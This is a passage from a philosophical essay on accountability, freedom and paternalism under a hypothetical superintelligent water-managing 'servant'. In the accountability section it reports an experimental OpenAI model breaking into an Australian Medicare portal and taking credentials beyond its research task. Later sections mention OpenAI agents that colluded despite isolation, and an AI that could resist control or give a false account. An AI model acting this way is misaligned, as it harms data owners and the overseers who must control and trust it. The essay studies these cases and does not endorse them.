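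If it went bankrupt after paying $40 million, the tests would save it only $320,000, so it would also have a reason to skip them. Compulsory insurance would help if any insurer were willing to price the risk. Making the assembly pay instead would compensate the children, but the money would come from taxpayers, including their parents. The members who chose the servant would lose very little unless voters punished them.

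### Answering for other people's mistakes

Government ministers also answer for decisions they never see, because their departments make so many of them each day. In 1954 the British agriculture minister, Sir Thomas Dugdale, resigned over his officials' handling of farmland at Crichel Down in Dorset. The state had bought the land for a bombing range before the war, and the officials hadn't let the former owner's family buy it back. In the parliamentary debate, the Home Secretary, Sir David Maxwell Fyfe, said that a minister needn't defend an official's action if he disapproved of it and hadn't known about it, but that he still had to tell Parliament what had gone wrong.

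This separates answering for a decision from being guilty of it. The assembly could likewise require the commissioner who rules on the servant's plans to explain the lead poisoning in public, say what she would change, and perhaps resign, even though she did not choose the river water.

There is a danger that people would pretend exactly that. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that blame for an automated system's failure often falls on a person who had little control over it. She compares the person nearest the controls to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The person absorbs the blame and so protects the system and the companies behind it.

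A crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 partly fits her description. A self-driving test car run by Uber killed a woman who was crossing the road. Prosecutors decided that Uber wasn't criminally liable, but the safety driver, whose job was to watch and take over if needed, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver was partly to blame, since investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. But it wasn't her decision that the car's factory-fitted emergency braking didn't work while Uber's software was driving.

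A commissioner who signed 200 of the servant's plans in an eight-hour day would have a little over two minutes for each. If one of those plans poisoned a town, her signature would be on it. People are bad at spotting a dangerous request after approving many safe ones, so she would probably have missed the problem even if she had tried hard. Blaming her might satisfy parents in the town, but it wouldn't make the next plan safer.

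Both the minister and the safety driver answer for something they didn't decide. The minister can reorganise her department, ask for more staff, or tell Parliament that the job is impossible, but the safety driver couldn't redesign the car. So it seems fair to make the commissioner answer for the servant only to the extent that she can change how it works. If the assembly decided that one person should sign 200 plans a day, its members should answer for that.

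### Meaningful human control

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven propose two conditions for the kind of control that would keep people responsible for a machine's actions. Neither condition requires a person to be operating the machine when it acts.

The first condition, tracking, requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. The second, tracing, requires someone involved in designing or operating the system to understand what it can do and what effects it might have, and to recognise that others could fairly hold her responsible for those effects.

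A servant that tries to obey would do very well on tracking, at least where its commanders have wishes to track. It would change a plan when it learned about a graveyard, which a simple pumping controller could never do. Tracing is harder to satisfy, because perhaps nobody understands what a superintelligence can do. So an obedient servant could act on its commanders' reasons even though nobody could properly take responsibility for the results.

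Limiting the servant to small price changes would improve tracing, because a commissioner could then understand the worst it could do without knowing how it picks each price. But a servant limited to such changes might never end the shortages.

### A score and a duty to oversee

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to two charges after a drive-by shooting in Wisconsin. A secret risk-scoring program rated him a high risk, and he received a six-year prison sentence. On appeal, in *State v. Loomis*, the state's Supreme Court held that a judge who consults such a score may not use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and must give other reasons that support the sentence on their own. Loomis lost, partly because the trial judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score.

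This rule keeps the judge answerable without requiring him to understand the program, because he has to give reasons that a higher court can review. But nobody can tell from those reasons whether he had already decided based on the score. The rule also depends on judges being able to sentence people without the program, as they did for centuries. A commissioner could give her own reasons for saving one valley and flooding another, but probably not for the chemical balance of the town's water. If she could give her own reasons for every decision, the basin would have little need for the servant.

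Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act puts more of the burden on design by requiring developers to build high-risk systems that people can oversee effectively. The overseers should be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when they are relying on it too much, and overrule or stop it. Some AI used for safety in supplying water counts as high-risk, so a servant running the basin's pumps could well fall under this duty. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026), an amending law has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses such as water supply, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

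The Act partly answers Elish's worry, because the fines for breaking these duties fall on the organisations that supply and use the system, not on the employee at the controls. But if nobody can properly understand a superintelligence's abilities and limits, its developer can't fully comply. Regulators would then have to forbid its use in the basin or accept mostly nominal oversight. If they accepted nominal oversight, the parents would have a named overseer who couldn't have prevented the poisoning.

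### OpenAI and the Medicare portal

In June 2026 an experimental OpenAI model broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Its task was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, its models were supposed to use published statistics for such questions. Instead, the model found a way to run commands on the server and retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. OpenAI said it did not access individual patient records. The case shows how people answer for an act that nobody ordered, although this model was not a servant that reliably tries to obey.

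For a long time, nobody who could ask questions about the breach knew about it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from government emails. The break-in happened on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, after a review covering billions of test and training runs, but the company told the Australian agency only on 10 September. It emailed an inbox for public tip-offs, where staff found the message almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach on 19 September.

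The first account was also wrong about credentials. OpenAI's email said there was no evidence that the model had accessed any, and a briefing for the responsible minister repeated this, but the company's later statement listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. An accurate account depended on OpenAI keeping records, searching them and correcting what it had said.

On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, appeared before a parliamentary committee in Sydney. The company's head, Sam Altman, declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon apologised and said OpenAI had waited to learn more of the facts. He agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI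 hadn't sent the email.

Kwon could answer these questions without knowing why the model had broken in, because they were about what people at OpenAI had known and done. Nobody at the hearing could impose a fine, but it still met Bovens's definition of accountability because Kwon had to explain the company's conduct, politicians questioned and condemned it, and the government was already considering new laws.

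Criminal punishment was less likely. The lawyer Blaine Hattie explained why in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026). An AI agent has no legal personality, so it can't have the intention or knowledge that offences such as unauthorised access require. A prosecutor would have to prove that a person or the company had them, which is very hard when the agent did something nobody had directed or foreseen. This is a form of Matthias's gap that a court might face. The AI researcher Toby Walsh thought Australia should prosecute anyway, since OpenAI could have prevented the break-in by disconnecting the computer from the internet.

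In November the Australian Federal Police said they had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened a criminal investigation. The same month, the government accepted a recommendation to consider a "failure to prevent" offence, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The offence would apply when a model does harm that its developer failed to take reasonable steps to prevent. This would avoid much of Hattie's difficulty, because a court could examine the developer's precautions without deciding what the agent intended. The government also plans a safety regulator that could impose large penalties. It has not published the full review behind these proposals, so the public can't fully judge how the government handled the breach.

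The scrutiny may already have changed OpenAI's behaviour. Kwon told the committee that the company had reported another hack to the New South Wales government within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. OpenAI had taken at least 29 days to report the Medicare breach after recording it. But one quick report in the week before a hearing is weak evidence of a lasting change. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged that, until Australia passes a law, AI companies can still decide whether to report such breaches, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

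### Who has to have understood the decision?

The sick children can get compensation even if no human understood why the servant chose river water. A court or a public fund needs to know that the new water made them ill and who has to pay. Investigators might need the servant's help to establish the cause, but they wouldn't need anyone who had followed its reasoning.

Making people answer for the servant can also lead them to choose it more carefully and give it narrower powers. To do this, they need to understand some of the risks, such as how often similar systems fail and how much damage this one could do, but they don't need to understand each decision. An assembly that would have to answer for poisoned water might insist on tests at people's taps without knowing anything about lead chemistry. But if the members can't tell a safe servant from a dangerous one, the threat of punishment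 won't help them choose, and they can only restrict what any servant is allowed to do.

The parents' demand for an explanation is harder to satisfy. Without understanding the choice of water, a commissioner could honestly tell them who gave the order, who knew about the illness and when, and why nobody had tested the taps, as Kwon did for OpenAI. To explain why river water had seemed better than a new well, she would need to understand the decision herself, at least afterwards, or repeat what the servant told her. A loyal servant would tell her the truth as it saw it, and a second AI might catch some errors. If the servant wasn't loyal, she could be passing on a cover story.

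The parents can fairly blame a person for the choice itself only if that person understood at the time what the water might do, or could have found out; an explanation afterwards is not enough. If the servant alone could have known, the parents can still blame the assembly for giving the servant so much power or the developer for testing it badly, but there may be no human they can fairly blame for choosing the river.

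## Are people free if the servant could disobey but never does?

Suppose the servant runs the basin for another fifty years without poisoning anyone and carries out every order the assembly gives it. Residents live where they like, plant what they like and complain openly about their bills. But if the servant decided to stop obeying, nobody could force it to obey. Whether these people are free depends on what freedom is, and two well-known theories imply opposite answers.

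The philosopher Isaiah Berlin held that people are free to the extent that others don't interfere with their choices. He compared options to doors, and a free person finds all of them open, including the ones she doesn't want to go through. By this standard, the residents are very free.

In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit adds a doorkeeper who could shut any of the doors whenever he liked. Even if he never does, people go through only because he lets them. The doorkeeper has the same standby control over them that the cowboy has over his cattle. Pettit therefore thinks freedom requires open doors and no doorkeeper. He calls this theory republican after the Roman republic and the thinkers it inspired, not the American party.

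### The kindly master

The usual example is a slave whose master never interferes with him. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit, 2026) explains that the Romans thought such a slave unfree, however much he was allowed to do, because he depended on his master's will. *Preserving Republican Freedom* (Lovett and Pettit, 2019) says the same of wives in nineteenth-century Britain and America. A wife was better off with a kind husband than with a cruel one, but both kinds of husband had the same power.

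Someone who thinks freedom is just non-interference could say that the kindly master's slave is free for now but in danger of losing his freedom. The republican reply builds on Berlin's objection to Hobbes, who thought that people are unfree only if something stops them from doing what they want. Berlin pointed out that a prisoner could then free himself by learning to like prison. Pettit finds a similar fault in Berlin's own view. According to Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, Pettit holds that people can't make themselves free by ingratiating themselves with the powerful. If non-interference were enough, a slave could free himself by flattering his master into leaving him alone. This is fairly persuasive, since flattery might get the slave a better life but wouldn't end his slavery.

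For Pettit, interference includes removing an option, penalizing it, lying about it and threatening to do any of these. An agent dominates a person if it can interfere more or less at will in her basic liberties. These are the choices that matter most for living well in her society, such as where to live, what to say and whom to associate with.

Republicans often call such power *arbitrary*. Pettit means only that nothing checks it, not that it is unfair or capricious, so even a wise master has arbitrary power over his slave. Simpson takes a contrasting example from Pettit, in which a man who drinks too much gives a friend the key to his drinks cabinet and makes him promise to return it only with a day's notice. When the friend won't hand over the key at once, he interferes with the drinker but doesn't dominate him, because the drinker set the terms. If the friend held on to the key for reasons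 of his own, even kind ones, he would dominate the drinker.

No law can protect people from every kind of interference, so the theory needs a standard for how much protection is enough. By Pettit's "eyeball test", people have enough when they can look one another in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to anyone because of that person's power to interfere with them. The test depends on people's reasons rather than their feelings, since a timid man may fear a neighbour who has no power over him and a contented slave may not fear his master.

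### Doorkeepers in today's software

In *Digital Domination*, Hamilton (2025) applies the theory to the AI behind online advertising and social media. One of his examples is a man who shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window, because adverts for rings might otherwise appear on his other devices and ruin the surprise. Nobody has interfered with him, but he is changing his behaviour to suit a system he can't control.

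The stakes there are low, as Hamilton admits. He worries more about companies' power to influence what people believe and how they vote by promoting some posts and hiding others. He accepts that recent research has eased some fears about this, but on the republican view the power is objectionable even if nobody uses it.

Hamilton doesn't think being able to delete their accounts makes people free. Avoiding Google's data collection would mean almost giving up the internet, and anyone who did so would still live under politicians elected by other users. People need what Pettit calls antipower, some power over those who have power over them. A button that asks an app not to track its user provides a little of this. Hamilton also wants explanations for recommendations, easier ways to override them, and international institutions that could hold the companies to account.

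It isn't obvious who the doorkeeper is in these cases. Hamilton discusses an argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram that algorithms can't dominate anyone because they have no will, though they may transmit their creators' will. That seems right for an advertising system, where the power belongs to the company. But a superintelligence that makes plans and understands what it could do is a much better candidate for a master in its own right.

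### Why a friendly machine might still be a master

The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky once said that computers might keep people as pets, if people were lucky. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, replies that a kind owner's pets are still pets. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, sets out Sparrow's argument in steps, roughly as follows:

1. People should want to be free.
2. If they should want to be free, they shouldn't want anything to dominate them.
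3. Anything that can interfere arbitrarily in their choices dominates them.
4. A friendly superintelligence could interfere arbitrarily in their choices.
5. So people shouldn't want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

The conclusion is important because it is about the best case. Luck compares developing superintelligence to boarding a plane. If the best a passenger could hope for was a hijacking that everyone survived, she wouldn't need to know the odds of a crash before deciding to stay home.

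The fourth premise needs the most defence. A friendly system might interfere only when this was good for people, but Sparrow answers that a dictator who did the same would still be a dictator. He relies on Pettit's early definition, under which power is arbitrary unless something *forces* its holder to track people's interests as they see them. A kind dictator's power is arbitrary under this definition because he tracks those interests only by choice.

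Sparrow then considers a system that asks people what they want, listens to them deliberate and carries out their decision. This system closely resembles the assembly's servant, and he grants that the idea has some merit. But he thinks that power is compatible with freedom only if it is "hostage to reason". Those who hold power must justify what they do in terms that citizens accept, and citizens who aren't convinced must be able to restrain them, if necessary by overthrowing them.

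The servant might be excellent at justifying itself, but people might be unable to overthrow it, since writers on superintelligence generally assume that it could defeat human attempts to limit its power. If people couldn't stop it, they would be at its mercy even while it carried out their every wish. Sparrow concludes that anyone who takes the prospect of superintelligence seriously should reconsider researching AI at all. He accepts that people should perhaps agree to become an AI's pets in some circumstances, but he regards that prospect as a threat.

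### Should people hope that God doesn't exist?

Luck points out that the same premises seem to apply to God, who could interfere in anyone's choices and couldn't be stopped. Anyone who accepts them should therefore hope that God doesn't exist. Many people hope that God does exist, including some who don't believe it, and Luck thinks they must reject at least one premise. His argument needs only a being with at least as much power, knowledge and goodness as a friendly superintelligence, not the God of a particular religion.

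Sparrow's argument might still apply to the machine if God differed from it in some relevant way, and Luck considers four possible differences. God would interfere only with good intentions, but Sparrow has already said that benevolence isn't enough. God might consult people before doing something like flooding the world, but they still couldn't remove him from power or look him in the eye as an equal. The last possible difference is that a perfectly good being can't want to do wrong. Sparrow suspects that a machine with limits like that wouldn't be a genuine agent. Luck replies that people don't usually think God's perfect goodness stops him from being an agent, and that most humans can't want to torture a child for fun but are still agents.

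This last comparison may help Sparrow more than Luck allows. Sparrow says that people could stay free only if a machine could never act against their interests, presumably because it could never want to. A perfectly good God might meet that standard by nature, unlike a merely friendly machine. But God could still overrule people for their own good, which Pettit also counts as domination, so the difference is only partial. Sparrow could also accept the conclusion, since some people find an all-powerful supervisor unattractive, however good he is.

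Luck himself rejects the first premise. He imagines two futures in which a friendly superintelligence helps people develop technologies that make them decadent and fearful, and they decide to attack every alien civilisation that might one day threaten their comfort. In the first future, the system can't act against humanity's interests, and humans destroy or dominate all other sentient life. In the second, it can, and it stops them. Luck thinks the second future is better, even though the system dominates people there. So he thinks people should want as much freedom as they can have while something could still stop them for the right reasons. He calls this being optimally free.

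Luck uses parents as an everyday example. Following the philosopher Anca Gheaus, he argues that if parents had no power to interfere arbitrarily in their children's choices, the children would lose more in care and intimacy than they gained in freedom. He doesn't claim that people would relate to a superintelligence as children do to parents. He concludes only that if creating a friendly superintelligence would be bad, the loss of freedom wouldn't be the reason. This assumes the system would be the right kind of agent, which he isn't confident about.

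The two futures show that preventing a massacre can matter more than freedom. Sparrow could accept this and still hold that losing freedom is bad. The two futures don't support an obedient servant, because the system in the better future disobeys, whereas a servant that followed every order would help launch the attack. If nobody could stop that servant, people would depend on its permission without getting the protection that made this worthwhile in Luck's example.

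### Three servants

Command gives the assembly control, in the republican sense, only if it would still work after two kinds of change. Lovett and Pettit require that people stay protected if their own wishes change and, more importantly, if the powerful party's wishes change. According to Simpson, Pettit normally counts only outside checks as protection, because even a morally committed master may give in to weakness or malice. The exception is an inner limit that makes someone unable to act, as a phobia does.

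| Servant | If the assembly's wishes changed | If the servant's wishes changed | What the assembly's command amounts to |
|---|---|---|---|
| It could disobey but doesn't want to | It would follow the new order | It would do as it liked | The servant's continuing choice |
| It can't want to disobey | It would follow the new order | They can't change in this way | Control, unless someone can remove the limit |
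| People can stop it | It would follow the new order | People would stop it | Control, as far as they would notice and could afford to act |

The first servant gives the assembly half of what control requires. If the members want a canal instead of a dam, they get a canal, which is more than a kindly master promises his slave. But they get it only because the servant still wants to obey. A human cook could also disobey, but her employer, unlike the assembly, could dismiss her, and the police could arrest her if she tried to poison him.

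The comparison with slavery isn't perfect, though. Sparrow expects people to pander to a superintelligence as pets do to their owners, but there is no point in flattering a servant that obeys however it is treated, unless people doubt that its obedience will last. Whether domination requires an exercise of power is one of the main disputes about the concept, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Pettit thinks it doesn't, so in his view the first servant dominates people. Still, they seem to have lost less than a slave who has to watch his master's mood.

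Under Pettit's exception for phobias, the second servant doesn't dominate the assembly, because it can't choose to disobey. Sparrow doubts that anyone could build such limits into a superintelligence. He also worries that a fixed idea of people's interests would diverge from what they want. Tying the limit to the assembly's orders would partly avoid this divergence, since the members can change their orders. But if the developer could remove the limit with a software update, the developer would be the master. The members might also be unable to tell the second servant from the first. By Pettit's standard they would be free of the second even if they didn't know it, but they would have good reason to worry about both.

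Sparrow's fourth premise is false of the third servant because people can check it, though perhaps not perfectly. Lovett and Pettit accept that total protection is impossible. They ask that people be as safe as possible whatever the powerful party wants, which is different from making interference unlikely overall.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one basin's servant has a 1 in 1,000 chance of turning against its assembly, and people would stop it nine times out of ten. Another basin's servant has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of turning, but nobody could stop it. In both basins the chance of an unstopped rebellion is 1 in 10,000. Someone who cared only about the likelihood of interference would have no reason to prefer either basin. A republican would prefer the first, because people there don't depend entirely on the servant's will. A more practical reason to prefer it is that both assemblies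 might have badly misjudged their servants. If both servants were in fact certain to turn, the first assembly would lose control one time in ten and the second every time.

By Luck's standard, the second and third servants are less attractive. In his first future, the massacre goes ahead because the system can't act against people's interests, and people who can stop their servant could also stop it from preventing something terrible. Luck's ideal is a fourth kind of system, which nobody can stop and disobeys only when it should. It wouldn't be a servant, and people would have to be very sure of its judgment before building it.

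### The villager's position

These verdicts are about the assembly. The villager who may lose her house to a reservoir is in a different position, because even a servant that can't disobey may be free to choose whether to flood her valley or another.

Pettit considers similar powers when he asks how a state can avoid dominating its citizens. One is the power to single people out instead of treating like cases alike, and another is the power to choose the laws everyone lives under. He would limit the first with constitutional rules and branches of government that check one another, and the second with elections, courts and protest. If the system works, it passes what he calls the tough-luck test. Someone who learns that the state will build a prison near her home should have good reason to think this was just bad luck and that officials who wished her well would have made the same decision.

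The villager can be fairly sure that the servant doesn't dislike her, but the master in the original example wasn't hostile either. Pettit's test also requires an adequate system of control in which she has an equal share. If the servant picks her valley to flood and she can't contest the choice, its good intentions don't give her that share. A rule that the assembly must vote before the servant floods any land would help, provided she could argue her case before the vote.

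### Could the neighbours dominate her too?

The philosopher Niko Kolodny objects that, if an unused power is enough for domination, the republican theory implies that nobody who lives near other people is free. No one could resist all her neighbours if they joined forces. The state can protect her from them, but then the state has that power over her. Citizens strong enough to control the state would also be strong enough to crush her. Kolodny says, in words that Pettit quotes, that the theory's assumptions "close off all avenues of escape".

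Simpson makes the same objection with a slave and three masters, any two of whom could together overpower him. If one master wants to overpower him and the other two are kind, the slave depends on the goodwill of those two, and it seems clear that they dominate him. If the third master becomes kind too, only his wishes have changed, and on Pettit's theory a master's goodwill can't make anyone free. So the slave is still unfree, and by the same reasoning so is everyone else.

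Pettit answers that an agent with the power to interfere is different from the possibility that such an agent might form. The kindly master already exists and knows what he can do, whereas neighbours would first have to become a group whose members each knew that the others would back them. The racist customers of a café may already be such a group when someone they despise walks in, and then they do dominate him. Where no such group exists, there is only a risk that one will form, and how much to worry depends on how likely that is. Citizens also don't need a general power to attack individuals in order to control their government. They act together through ready-made plans, such as voting and going to court, and no such plan exists for persecuting one person. Similarly, drivers can follow the rules of the road together without having a joint power to attack cyclists.

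This answer is more convincing for a crowd of strangers than for three masters who could settle the matter in one conversation. Even if it succeeds completely, it doesn't apply to the servant, a single agent that already runs the pumps and presumably knows what it could do. A republican can therefore say that the servant dominates people and the neighbours don't. Gädeke (2019) offers another way to separate them, by distinguishing domination, which has a structural side, from merely opportunistic power. Neighbours who could ambush someone have opportunistic power, while a servant that the basin's institutions have put in charge of everyone's water seems to have structural power.

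Pettit's distinction is less comforting when there are several AIs. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were meant to be isolated from one another, yet they formed a group. An assembly that relied on a second AI to restrain its servant would have to consider how easily the two could work together.

Simpson concludes that people can't be free without relying on one another's virtue, so a theory of freedom has to take that virtue into account. If he is right, the servant's good character might contribute to people's freedom as their neighbours' decency does. But depending on many neighbours can be safer than depending on one servant. If it took ten neighbours to overpower someone, and each had an independent 10 per cent chance of turning on her, all ten would do so one time in ten billion, whereas a single servant with the same chance would do so one time in ten. Real neighbours influence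 one another, so the first figure is much too optimistic, but more than one of them would still usually have to turn on her.

Kolodny thinks that people's real complaint is about inferiority, meaning standing below another human being as in a caste system. Pettit objects that this makes too much depend on attitudes. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, the law and customs of the time give Nora's husband power over her. If inferiority were the whole problem, his goodwill would solve it.

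Kolodny also holds that only a human being can be someone's superior. Presumably a machine couldn't make the residents inferior even if they had no way to stop it, but the hundred assembly members who command it could. A perfectly obedient servant would give them more power over the villager than any government has ever had over its citizens. For Kolodny, officials' power needn't make anyone inferior if certain conditions are met. For example, officials must use it only for impersonal reasons, live under the same rules as everyone else and have to answer to citizens. By that standard, the villager should worry more about whether the assembly has to listen to her than about whether the servant might disobey the assembly.

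## If the servant's judgment is good, is anyone harmed by its deciding?

The villager could get her hearing before the assembly and gain nothing from it. If the servant already knows what she would say, gives it the right weight and then chooses well, it's hard to name anything she would lose by staying at home. Someone who would happily leave such decisions to the servant could argue as follows:

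1. To harm someone is to set back her interests.
2. Good judgment about what to do serves people's interests.
3. So a servant with good judgment harms nobody by deciding for them.

The first step is roughly how the American philosopher Joel Feinberg defined harm. He was defending John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which says that society may restrict a person's freedom only to prevent harm to others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law* (2006) names Feinberg and Joseph Raz as the principle's main recent defenders.

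Everyday life seems to support the argument. An airline passenger doesn't choose the altitude, and a patient under anaesthetic doesn't choose where the surgeon cuts. Neither seems to lose anything, and most people would much rather not make those decisions.

Obedience is worth having as insurance because nobody can be certain that a servant's judgment is good. But the argument is about what people would lose even if they were certain, so it makes sense to assume the judgment is good and see whether the conclusion follows.

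### Good by whose standards?

An old man in the basin drinks from his own well. He likes the taste of iron in the water and knows it is slightly bad for him. The well also lowers a spring that his neighbour's goats depend on.

If good judgment means judging by the man's own standards, the servant should mend his pump. If it means judging what is best for his welfare, the servant should connect him to the mains, which might let him live a few months longer. If it means judging what is morally best, perhaps the servant should close the well for the sake of the goats. The servant could be excellent at all three kinds of judgment and still not know which to use.

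Philosophers draw similar lines within paternalism, which means interfering with someone for her own good without her consent. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* (2002), a weak paternalist interferes only with means that would defeat a person's own ends, for example by making people who want to be safe wear seat belts. A strong paternalist also overrides the ends, and would make a motorcyclist wear a helmet even if he really prefers the wind in his hair to safety. Other paternalists want to improve people's morals, even if this doesn't make their lives better in any other way.

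The argument's second step is safest when "good" means good by the person's own standards. It is false when "good" means morally good, because a morally good decision can set back someone's interests for the sake of other people's. To use invented numbers, suppose a reservoir gives 20,000 people downstream 1 point of benefit each and takes 50 points from each of 200 villagers. The total gain is 20,000 points and the total loss is 10,000, so building it may well be right, but it still harms the 200 villagers.

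The assembly could compensate them out of the gains, which would leave nobody worse off if money can replace what they lost. The argument therefore works best for decisions that affect only one person, or where everyone who loses gets full compensation.

### An interest in deciding

Even when a decision affects only one person, she may have an interest in making it herself. Mill thought so, and says in *On Liberty* that a man's way of arranging his life is best "because it is his own mode", not because it is the best in itself. He grants that someone could be guided along a good path and kept out of harm's way without ever using his own judgment, but asks what he would then be worth as a human being. He also imagines machines in human form that build houses, grow corn and try court cases, and thinks that exchanging people for them would be a considerable loss.

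Part of Mill's argument is that judgment, like a muscle, gets stronger only with use, so people who never choose become bad at choosing. This would worry an assembly that might one day have to manage without its servant, but it doesn't show that deciding is good in itself, because a servant could set people exercises to keep their judgment strong.

Exercises wouldn't make someone part author of her own life, which is what Raz values in autonomy. If a servant chose her work, her town and her friends, and chose well, she might have a very good life but would have done little to shape it.

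Robert Nozick's experience machine, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), is the best-known attempt to show that people want more than good experiences. Someone floats in a tank while the machine gives her any experiences she likes, such as writing a great novel. Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in, because they want to do things and not just feel as if they were doing them. The example has limited force against the servant, whose dams are real. But Nozick also imagines a *result* machine, which is much more like the servant because it produces in the real world whatever result a person would have produced. He finds this disturbing too, because the machine would be living people's lives for them.

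People also can't get achievement from someone else's good judgment. A farmer who spends ten years working out how to grow almonds on half the water has done something difficult well. If the servant tells her how on the first day, she gets the almonds without the achievement. But the basin keeps the extra water she would have used during those ten years, and neighbours who are short of water might reasonably think that matters more.

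So people probably have an interest in deciding for themselves, and a servant that decides everything sets that interest back. The argument's second step is therefore too simple, but this doesn't show that the person is worse off overall. Suppose a young woman must choose between her parents' orchard and a music school. Left alone, she would choose a life worth 80 to her, and the servant would choose one worth 90. She is worse off under the servant only if making the choice herself is worth more than 10.

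But she can hear the servant's advice before she chooses. If she then chooses a life worth 88, making the choice herself needs to be worth only a little more than 2 for her to be better off than if the servant had decided. With good advice, people lose much less by keeping their decisions. Defenders of delegation should therefore compare the servant's choice with what a well-advised person would choose, which makes delegation harder to defend.

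Economists might ask what people would accept in exchange for giving up decisions. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) models people who care about both their goods and their rights to autonomy. It calls an autonomy right non-fungible if no change in goods alone could replace or compensate for what the right adds to a person's welfare. If some rights are non-fungible, a servant that took one away from a person would harm her however much water it gave her.

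Few people seem likely to be harmed. People sell control over their working hours every time they take a job. A person might refuse to sell the right to choose whom she marries at any price, yet give up her say over pipe widths for nothing. If people's interest in deciding varies this much from one choice to another, the servant could make nearly all the choices in the water plan without harming that interest much.

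The interest is also weaker for the assembly's choices than for people's choices about their own lives. A resident with one vote among half a million isn't the author of the dam in the way she is the author of her career. She may still value taking part, as a singer in a large choir does even though nobody would notice if she stopped, but losing that would be a smaller loss than losing control of her career.

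### Wrongs that harm nobody

Someone can be wronged without losing anything. Ripstein (2006), in *Beyond the Harm Principle*, starts from Mill's remark that each individual is sovereign over his own body and mind, and argues that anyone who takes it seriously has to give up the harm principle. His example is a stranger who lets himself into a house while the owner is out, naps in her bed, and leaves everything as it was, so that she never finds out. He hasn't harmed her, at least on a narrow view of harm, but he has wronged her, because it was up to her who slept in her bed.

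Suppose the servant runs a pipe under a family's garden one night while they are away, puts the lawn back as it was, and slightly raises the value of the house. On Ripstein's view, it has wronged them, no matter how good its judgment about pipes is.

Ripstein's point applies only where people have authority. The family has authority over its garden, but no single resident has any over the pumping rate of an aquifer. The assembly may have that authority, and if it told the servant to set the rate, the servant is like a guest who has been given a key. So the objection is strong against a servant that takes over people's private affairs, but weak against one that runs the pumps under orders.

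Seana Shiffrin thinks paternalism is wrong because of what it implies about another person's judgment. She calls it an "intrusion into and insult to" that person's range of agency. Groll (2012) reports in *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will* that Shiffrin doesn't think a paternalist has to be concerned with the other person's welfare. It can be enough that he does something that is hers to do, on the grounds that he knows better or could do it better.

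A superintelligence would know better than we do, so the charge that it insults us by deciding for us is less straightforward. Telling a bad swimmer that he swims badly may be tactless, but it is true. LSE's *Identity Threat* answers, much as Estlund answers experts who think they are bosses, that knowing better does not entitle someone to decide for another person. If Tina takes over her friend Ursula's educational choices for Ursula's own good, Ursula may admit that Tina chooses better and still resent the interference.

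Cholbi (2016), in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, also holds that people owe deference even to those who don't reason very competently. In his view the intrusion is the basic wrong and the insult follows from it. This makes his account easier to apply to a machine, which can certainly intrude even if one doubts that its conduct expresses contempt for anyone. And if the servant chooses which crops a farmer grows because the assembly told it to, the insult comes from the members who gave the order.

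These wrongs don't settle what the servant should do. Cholbi thinks paternalism is a serious but not always decisive objection to an act, and that its weight depends on how the act engages with a person's will and how much good it does. Asking a friend not to bring birthday presents so that he saves money is a mild case, while secretly disabling the adverts on his computer for the same reason is worse. Withholding a fact can also be paternalistic, so a servant that kept quiet about a small leak to spare a nervous family worry would need an excuse too.

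Mill allowed an exception: if a man who speaks only Japanese is about to step onto a damaged bridge and nobody can warn him, a passer-by may hold him back until it is clear that he knows the danger. A superintelligence would have this excuse less often than people do, because it could warn people in their own language. It might still lack the time to explain, or face a danger that no human could understand.

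### How patients and passengers differ

The airline passenger, like the taxi passenger, chose where to go. If the pilot took her to a different city, she could rightly complain, even if she would have liked that city better. A servant that decides what counts as a shortage, or how many homes a dry month is worth, is making some of the choices that passengers keep for themselves.

She could also compare airlines. Many have flown for decades, investigators publish reports on their crashes, and she can take the train instead. The basin has only one servant, and nobody has a long record of other superintelligences to compare it with.

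Finally, the passenger gives up very little of her life. Someone who takes four three-hour flights a year spends 12 of the year's 8,760 hours, or about 0.14 per cent, under a pilot's control. She can direct the rest herself. Her case doesn't show that handing over most of one's life would be equally harmless.

Some people hand over control of most of their lives and seem to flourish. A monk who takes a vow of obedience lets his abbot decide where he lives and what he does each day. But he chose the vow himself, usually after years of trying out the life, and others couldn't have taken it for him by voting. If an assembly votes 51 to 49 to give the servant power over everyone's work, the residents haven't made anything like that vow.

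Patients fit the argument even less well than passengers. Groll describes Bob, who needs a feeding tube after a stroke. Bob understands that the operation carries little risk and would do him a lot of good, but he refuses it. Groll assumes everyone agrees that the doctor should respect his refusal, though she may try to change his mind. She knows more medicine than Bob and may be right about what is good for him. Patients let doctors decide how to operate, but they still decide whether to have the operation.

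### The servant that hands decisions back

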